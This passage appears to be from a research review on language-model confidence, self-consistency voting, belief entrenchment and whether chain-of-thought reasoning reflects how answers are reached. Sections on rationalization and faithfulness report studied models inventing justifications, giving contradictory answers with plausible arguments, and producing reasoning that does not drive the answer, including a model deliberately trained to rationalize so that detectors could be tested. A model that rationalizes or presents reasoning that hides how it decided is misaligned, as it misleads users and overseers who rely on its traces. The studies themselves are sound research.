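On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong even when agreement is high. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small non-reasoning models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Choosing the most common answer raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average can still rise because some questions gained as much as 70 points, while the largest loss was 47. The harmed questions also include those the model rarely answered correctly anyway, where accuracy could fall only slightly.

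On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did worse on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least. These groups of questions are small, but a larger model showed a similar weakness. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1's most common answer on GPQA Diamond was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of samples agreed. That figure is approximate because the audit used runs that students had submitted without recording the exact model version. Some of the agreement also reflected the position of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

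Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data to ask why wrong answers agree so strongly. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of its 50-sample runs on GPQA Diamond. They simulated independent samples for each question, using the model's accuracy and its preferences among wrong answers in other runs of the same question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement observed in those wrong runs, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where the model can give any number. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. A stable preference for a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most wrong consensus, though the simulation doesn't show where the preference comes from.

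Training affects how well agreement predicts accuracy. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared training methods on problems unlike the training data. Among problems where more than 60% of samples agreed, the accuracy of the most common answer rose with agreement from 0.60 to 0.89 under one method but fell from 0.53 to 0.43 under another. A threshold such as "trust the answer if 80% of samples agree" might work for the first model and fail for the second.

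### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, eight times on each problem, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. This probability was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for instance, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It was also higher in all nine comparisons limited to problems both modes got wrong at least twice, so the increase doesn't occur merely because the problems left unsolved with thinking on are harder.

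Reasoning thus weakens the assumption that faulty chains reach different answers. It also leaves fewer problems where this matters, since fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. The two effects roughly cancelled, and voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH-500 in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Agreement remained a good guide to correctness on that dataset, though a slightly worse one with thinking on. For the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 with thinking and 0.952 without. But a measure can rank answers well overall and still miss errors that a model makes consistently. Althoubi describes work by Tan and colleagues in which a measure based on the spread of answers had an AUROC of 0.46, worse than chance, at detecting errors repeated in all 15 samples. Its AUROC was 0.88 for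 errors where the answers varied.

### When agreement rates are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why agreement rates are calibrated in some models and settings. As described in the last section, base models were well calibrated on short answers. This held across four datasets and even for models with under a billion parameters.

Their theory connects calibration to the loss that pretraining minimizes. Consider the questions where the largest group of responses has probability $c$. One could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every response in that group by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling so that the total is one. If $y$ is the reference answer, the loss on a question becomes

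$$L(\tau) = -\log p(y) - \tau\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is in the group}] + \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}).$$

Averaging over these questions and taking the derivative at $\tau = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d\tau}\bigg|_{\tau=0} = c - \text{accuracy}.$$

The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident, so lowering the probability of its most probable answers would reduce the loss. No such adjustment helps when $c$ equals accuracy. A model is therefore calibrated if training has reached a point where none of these adjustments reduces its loss.

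To make the adjustment, a model has to know $c$ before it writes the first token. A chain of thought is useful because it reaches answers the model couldn't have predicted at the start, but that also prevents the model from calibrating itself this way. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, the models and response styles for which the add-on predicted this distribution most accurately were also the best calibrated.

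The theory doesn't predict whether a poorly calibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident. Like the base models, instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. So at an agreement rate of 0.6, the leading answer can be very probably right on an easy set of problems but rather doubtful on a hard one. The theory also doesn't cover training methods that reward good answers, and instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. Developers sometimes reward a model for giving its own majority answer (see the section on training rewards).

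### What models learn about their own accuracy

A model might know more about its reliability than its agreement rate shows. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here is the probability that the original model gives to the right option. The researchers compared the predictions with this figure and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

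$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally, its consistency is 0.82. Its accuracy is 0.95 if that option is right and less than 0.02 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from the training set, with confidence read from a probe instead of the model's words. But the trained confidence often followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On medical questions from held-out specialties, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on many questions where the model consistently picked a wrong option.

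On arithmetic, by contrast, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. When Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on medical and science questions, the predictions followed consistency again. Across individual questions, too, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

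Yax and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how well they did on familiar kinds of question, and otherwise relied on how strongly they favoured an answer. A model can favour a wrong answer as strongly as a right one, so it may have no internal sign that distinguishes them. It needn't be overconfident on average, because confidence based only on consistency is calibrated if the model is right as often as its consistency suggests. But that confidence will still be high for wrong answers the model strongly favours.

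The models answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't rule out that reasoning could uncover such errors. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), a related study of stated confidence, found no significant evidence that models know their own particular strengths and weaknesses. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problems when asked how confident they were.

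### Giving confident chains more votes

If some chains are more reliable than others, a weighted vote could do better than a simple majority. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) describes the classical solution, which gives a voter with confidence $c_i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \log\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}.$$

If each vote is weighted by the log-odds of its confidence, one voter at 90% counts as much as 55 voters at 51%. This rule is optimal if the votes are independent and each confidence is the true probability of being right. Samples from one model usually meet neither condition.

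Wang and colleagues tried weighting each answer by the model's probability for its reasoning chain, adjusted for length. With these weights, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted majority vote. The weights were too similar to have much effect. To overturn a vote of 300 to 212, for example, the minority's chains would need an average weight more than 1.4 times that of the majority's.

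DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep Think with Confidence*, also removes chains before the vote. It scores every token in a chain by

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ most probable tokens at that position. The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. A chain's confidence can be the average over all its tokens, over the last 2,048, or over its least confident stretch. DeepConf keeps the most confident chains, often the top 10%, and takes a weighted vote among them.

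Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, with 512 chains per problem, weighting chains by average confidence without removing any left accuracy unchanged at 83.0%. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence improved accuracy on average, but raised it a lot in some combinations and lowered it a lot in others.

| Model and competition | Plain majority | Top 10% by average confidence | Top 10% by confidence near the end |
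|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 88.9% |
| Average of all 23 | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.5% |

Accuracy fell when the most confident chains agreed on a wrong answer, because the filter discarded the less confident chains that had been winning the vote for the right one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem, and the fall from 92.9% to 80.3% is almost four. Keeping the most confident 90% of chains was safer but changed accuracy little.

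The savings in computation are more dependable than the gains in accuracy. DeepConf can finish 16 chains, use them to set a confidence threshold, and stop any later chain that drops below it. It also stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agrees. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 84.7%, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the full vote.

Althoubi tested weighted voting without filtering, using eight samples per problem and 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote gave the same result as the majority 98.5% of the time, and where it differed it was right in 56.3% of cases. A confidence signal can also reverse direction when a model reasons. In a formula combining six signals, the answer's token probability counted in favour of correctness for Qwen3-8B with thinking off and against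 it with thinking on. Giving extra votes to the chains with the highest answer probability could then favour wrong answers.

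## How can weighing evidence be told apart from rationalization?

A model is rationalizing when its reasoning supports an answer it already favours and would have kept no matter what the reasoning found. If it is weighing evidence, the answer depends on what the reasoning finds. Because the difference is whether the reasoning affects the answer, a reader can't tell from the text of a single trace which one happened.

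*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to rationalize, so that detection methods could be checked against a known case. Its training prompts gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning that led there. An ordinary comparison model learned from the same reasoning, word for word, so the same text can come from rationalization or ordinary reasoning.

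A simple test is to compare a model's answers with and without reasoning. Matching answers don't prove rationalization, because a model may seriously consider the alternatives and return to its first choice, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found matching answers mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was strong, and a good reasoner would seldom change its mind on those either. Probes and forced early answers, which the next section covers, have the same limitation.

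*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler's explanation is that they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and check how well it fits the evidence, at the expense of considering alternatives. Similar behaviour in a language model could have a different cause.

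### Why the expected change of mind is zero

Someone who knew that another hour of thought would leave them more convinced should already be more convinced now. A rational reasoner can expect its belief to change, but the changes it expects must average out to zero. If $b$ is the probability it gives to a claim,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{now}} \mid b_{\text{now}}\,] = 0.$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. It concerns the average change, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high probability of weak evidence one way must be balanced by a low probability of strong evidence the other way. For example, a reasoner who is 90% confident may have a nine-in-ten chance of rising to 95% if there is a one-in-ten chance of falling to 45%.

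The property is compatible with the rise in confidence described earlier. The doctor who gave illness A a probability of 0.6 has a 58% chance of a test result that raises it to 0.93 and a 42% chance of one that lowers it to 0.14. On average, the test doesn't move her towards A, the illness she already favoured, because her expected belief in A is still 0.60. But her expected confidence in whichever illness is likelier rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

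Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive an exact relation between the two. For a rational reasoner, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as $b(1-b)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{now}})^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[b_{\text{now}}(1-b_{\text{now}}) - b_{\text{later}}(1-b_{\text{later}})\bigr].$$

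For the doctor, both sides equal 0.151. A reasoner whose certainty regularly grows by more than its beliefs have moved isn't updating rationally. People can err in the opposite direction. Augenblick and Rabin found that, in a dataset of more than 3,000 human forecasters, beliefs moved 20% more than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified.

Unlike the doctor, who received a test result, a model that only thinks for longer receives nothing from outside. *Logical Induction* (2016) extends the property to this case. It describes an idealized reasoner that improves its beliefs about logical facts partly by thinking for longer. Its "No Expected Net Update" theorem proves that the reasoner's current belief equals the belief it expects to have later. The theorem holds in the long run for an ideal reasoner, so it is a demanding standard for a real model.

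A test of rationality also has to measure the model's belief about whether York is correct. The chance that a run will end in "York" can't be used instead, because it stays level on average for every model, rational or not.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to move beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. They take the belief before and after reasoning on many questions and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the prior belief:

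$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon.$$

The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. It should be zero for a rational reasoner, positive if beliefs that start higher tend to rise more, and negative if they tend to fall back.

Suppose a model begins four yes-or-no questions with beliefs in "yes" of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and ends with 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. The average prior is 0.5 and the average change is zero, so

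$$M = \frac{(-0.3)(-0.1) + (-0.1)(-0.05) + (0.1)(0.05) + (0.3)(0.1)}{0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09} = \frac{0.07}{0.20} = 0.35.$$

Each extra 0.1 of initial belief predicts an extra rise of 0.035. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so it also works for questions that have none.

He et al. applied the score in three domains. The first was forecasting, with questions from Metaculus and Polymarket whose outcomes the models couldn't have seen in training. The second was r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third, the models decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. He et al. tested six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models) with no system prompt, with a prompt to be critical of their own prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only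 for their existing belief. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a number to the tested model's belief after each step.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Averaged over the six models, they were:

| Domain | No prompt | Critical thinking | Argue for existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
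| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

In forecasting, the prompts had the expected effect. But in paper review, telling the models to argue only for their existing belief lowered the average score to about zero, and all three negative scores come from this condition. A measure of entrenchment shouldn't fall when models are told to be entrenched. This may be because a belief can't go above 1. If one-sided reasoning pushes nearly every belief close to that limit, the beliefs that started lower rise the most. He and colleagues report an overall average of 0.086 for paper review, which matches their table of individual scores only if the negative scores are treated as positive. With the correct signs, the average is 0.057.

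The scores look small partly because they apply to a single reasoning step. At the forecasting average of 0.037, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by about two percentage points in one step. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, the gap would grow by about 44% ($1.037^{10} \approx 1.44$).

DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the group, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others, which fits the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found in reasoning models. One model is weak evidence, though, and He and colleagues say they have not studied reasoning models systematically. They also had each model debate a copy of itself, and they conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. That was true of forecasting, where 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, but in paper review the debate scores averaged 0.143, well above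 those for chain of thought.

In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. Always answering 0.5 would give exactly 0.25, so these forecasts were poor even without entrenchment. Although He and colleagues call the link causal, it is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and method, and they did not establish the link for paper review. Across the experiments, reasoning moved beliefs slightly towards the truth on average.

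### What else can move the score

A positive score can mean that the first belief was too close to even odds. In the worked example, suppose that "yes" is correct for 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of questions like the four given. Then the final beliefs are perfectly calibrated, and reasoning has corrected the first ones. If "yes" is instead correct for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of them, the first beliefs were calibrated and reasoning made the model overconfident. The score is 0.35 in both cases. It shows that the earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, but we need the outcomes to tell which are wrong.

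Confirmation bias is easier to isolate when the right response to new information is known. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models updates that strengthen a conclusion, weaken it, or leave it unchanged. It then compares their accuracy when an update agrees with their current answer and when it conflicts. Starting out too cautious would not by itself explain lower accuracy on the conflicting updates.

The judge model is another weak point. It is told to report its own belief "as an independent third-party observer", including an initial belief before any reasoning. The score may therefore measure how a trace affects a reader rather than what the reasoning model would have said if asked. Other judge models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78), as did two people who each rated about 20 problems (0.88 and 0.72), but this agreement doesn't show that they recovered the reasoning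 model's own belief.

The judge also sees the whole trace at once, although it is told to rate each step using only what came before. If knowing the ending influences its first rating, that rating already contains part of the later change, which raises the slope. For example, if priors and changes have equal variance across questions and the first rating includes 5% of the later change, a perfectly rational reasoner would score about 0.05.

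Random error in the ratings has the opposite effect. When the judge happens to rate the first belief too high, the change that follows looks too low. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that a rational reasoner's score then tends to

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating error and $\operatorname{Var}(b)$ that of the true beliefs. If the ratings are typically off by 0.05 and the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the result is −0.06. Akke and colleagues confirmed the bias in a simulation, where a rational agent scored −0.035, and removed it by using the belief from one step earlier in the calculation. Random error therefore can't explain the mostly positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have made them too low.

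With this correction, Akke and colleagues tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results. The slope was always negative, meaning that the models changed their beliefs too much in response to each batch of data, especially the first. Models became entrenched when they reasoned about a fixed set of information but overreacted when new data kept arriving, so entrenchment is not a fixed trait of language models.

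A score of zero doesn't show that a model has weighed evidence, either. In the earlier example, the model's chains split 60–40 between A and B, and it ends up 99% sure of whichever answer the chain reaches. If its initial belief in A was 0.6, its average final belief in A is 0.598, so the expected change is almost zero. Yet the model becomes nearly certain each time because of which chain it happened to write. On a set of questions like this one, the Martingale Score would be −0.02 even though the model was extremely overconfident.

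Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, encountered the same ambiguity with token probabilities, which need no judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probability for each option should have stayed constant, but it drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. As Kim and colleagues note, steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. Steady averages don't prove good judgment either, because a model that always repeated its first answer would also have them.

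### Contradictions that need no answer key

Some tests look for answers that can't all be right, so they don't need to measure a prior belief. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". A model that answers no to both and argues plausibly each time can't be following one consistent line of reasoning.

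Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both versions of a question about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. One of those 126 runs included the argument that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

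Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini met the criteria on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens on 0.04% (two pairs). For the models with low rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer met the criteria when the researchers sampled more responses.

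Claude's rate rose slightly when its thinking budget was raised to 64,000 tokens. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information, Claude now invented grounds for a yes or a no, much as Zhao and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b make up supporting details. The test doesn't fully establish rationalization, since rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls. But Arcuschin and colleagues found evidence against that alternative explanation: the biases were partly detectable in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

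Debates provide a similar check on confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning. One side wins each debate, so the two chances should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%. The overconfidence gap is therefore mean confidence minus 50 percentage points, which can be calculated without judging the debates.

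| Condition | After the opening speech | After the closing speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| A model against its copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, told its chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Between different models, the gap grew from 23 to 33 points as the debaters read each other's arguments. Prasad and Nguyen overstate the case when they call it logically impossible for both sides of a single debate to be above 75%, because each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's and could reasonably have been more confident for that reason. But an average of 83% across debates can't be calibrated.

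The models' initial confidence was not unusual by human standards, since college debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The rise in confidence is the clearer fault because it was predictable before the debate began, which violates the martingale property. The Martingale Score could still fail to detect it, because if every debater gained ten percentage points, the intercept $\beta_0$ would be 0.1 and the slope zero. The most telling condition is the one in which the models knew their chance was 50%, because they began with the correct figure and three rounds of arguing moved them away from it.

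These figures concern the chance of winning, not the chance that the motion is right. The debaters also had to defend the side they were given, much like the people in Koehler's experiments who had to explain a possibility. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they would, confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Conversely, when Yoon and colleagues cut the rival answers out of a chain of thought, the model's overconfidence grew.

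## Has the model settled on its answer before it finishes reasoning?

Models often settle on an answer before they finish reasoning, especially on questions they could have answered without it. On harder problems, they try answers and drop them before reaching the final one. Researchers detect early commitment by interrupting the chain of thought, predicting the final answer from the model's internal activity, or editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. These methods don't measure whether the model is too confident, and an answer that never changed may have been right from the start.

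### Forcing an early answer

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought off after each sentence, made it answer from the partial chain, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full chain. The model was a chat model with 175 billion parameters, and its chains averaged only four sentences. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them much. Answers on LogiQA, a logic test, were the second most dependent on the chain, after AQuA, but accuracy rose by only one point.

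Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three open reasoning models with much longer chains. After each sentence $i$, they ended the reasoning, prompted for a final answer, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of the model's top choice. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

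In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model usually went from no clear answer to its final one in a single sentence. Google's Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Both models kept hedging and rechecking afterwards, but their answers stayed the same.

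The boundary may just be the sentence where the model finishes its calculation, so finding one doesn't mean that the model decided before doing the work. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and kept the rest only if reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. The early commitments they describe were therefore to right answers.

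Forcing an answer can also affect the result, because the prompt makes the model commit to an answer it might have gone on to re-examine. The method shows which answer the model would give if stopped at that point, but not whether it had finished considering alternatives.

### Predicting the answer from internal activity

A probe can follow the model without interrupting it. The probes in earlier sections predict whether an answer is right, but here researchers train them to predict which answer the model will give. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activity of five small chat models at the last token before the chain of thought. They averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

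$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

For a new question, they predicted the answer from how closely the model's activity pointed in the direction of $w$. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | AUROC for predicting the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% → 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0.996 |
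| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% → 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% → 89.6% | 0.878 |

The final answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the most.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The activity might encode a feature of the question, such as a clash of dates, that the model will use only later. To test this, Cox and colleagues added multiples of $w$ to the activity as the model wrote. This changed more answers than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one altered run, the model justified its new answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. The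 same procedure changed few answers in the one reasoning model they tested.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers tried to predict the final answer from unfinished traces with a probe, a forced answer, and a monitoring model that read only the text. The monitor had to say when the text didn't yet indicate an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general exam questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder questions in GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

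For DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace at rates that differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so about half the difference remained on the harder GPQA Diamond questions. Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than difficulty, but they had excluded questions that models could answer immediately.

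Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave the final answer a probability above 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. "Performative" suggests that the model was putting on a show for the reader, which the experiment can't establish. The monitor was bound to lag behind the probe whenever the model examined the options before naming one, as a careful reasoner with a strong first guess would.

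They also report that backtracking and sudden realizations occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading, but their figures show a weaker relationship. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer never fell below 90%. About 2.0% of the steps in those traces contained a reconsideration, a realization or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such steps are therefore some evidence that the model hasn't settled on its answer, but they also appear when it seems to have done so.

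### Changing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of a chain and let the model continue from there. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached it independently of the reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a similar test but counted an unchanged answer as a success.

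In one experiment, researchers interrupted correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own chain eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

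An unchanged answer can mean either that the model detected the error or that the altered text didn't affect its answer. The continuations suggest that models often detected the error. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. After one invented fact, for example, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions of the problem. When another model paraphrased the chain, keeping its content but removing much of the doubt, accuracy fell more consistently than after the inserted errors.

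The test used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models may have recovered because they could easily solve those problems again. The test doesn't show that models find their own mistakes on problems beyond their ability. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports less recovery. The models in that study could identify most unhelpful thoughts, but tended to follow them when researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning.

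Models can also have an answer ready before they reason, then give it up too easily when the text argues for another. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers didn't seem to depend on the reasoning. But a misleading chain of thought changed more than half the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though reasoning helped least on that task.

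Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the commitment boundary matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. The setup made the answer more likely to survive the later changes, because they left the original derivation intact, whereas the earlier changes applied to a chain that stopped at the boundary. When the researchers altered half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text still had some influence.

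### Reflection that only confirms

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a chain of reasoning first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had a language model mark every point where a solution produced a candidate answer. They call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

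More than 90% of reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures understate how useful reflection is when the first answer is wrong. When the first answer is right, a successful check can only confirm it. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, a gain of three percentage points removes 15% of its errors. The model also does some reasoning before it reaches its first candidate answer, and it does more on harder problems. The study therefore shows that models seldom change an answer once they have worked it out, but not that they choose one before they start reasoning.

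Real changes of answer are easier to find earlier in the chain. Scalena and colleagues found that in many of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 solutions, the model would first have given a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a similar change in DeepSeek-R1, which was about 90% confident in an answer that followed the rules of Python 2 before it identified the question as one about Python 3. Both the trace and the probe's reading then changed to the correct answer.

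More reasoning doesn't always correct even a simple mistake. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs under each of five system prompts, with thinking on or off. In an earlier run, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many traces before they reached an answer, which made thinking appear to help. The experiment used one question and one small model, so it can't show how common such failures are.

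### What the trace leaves out

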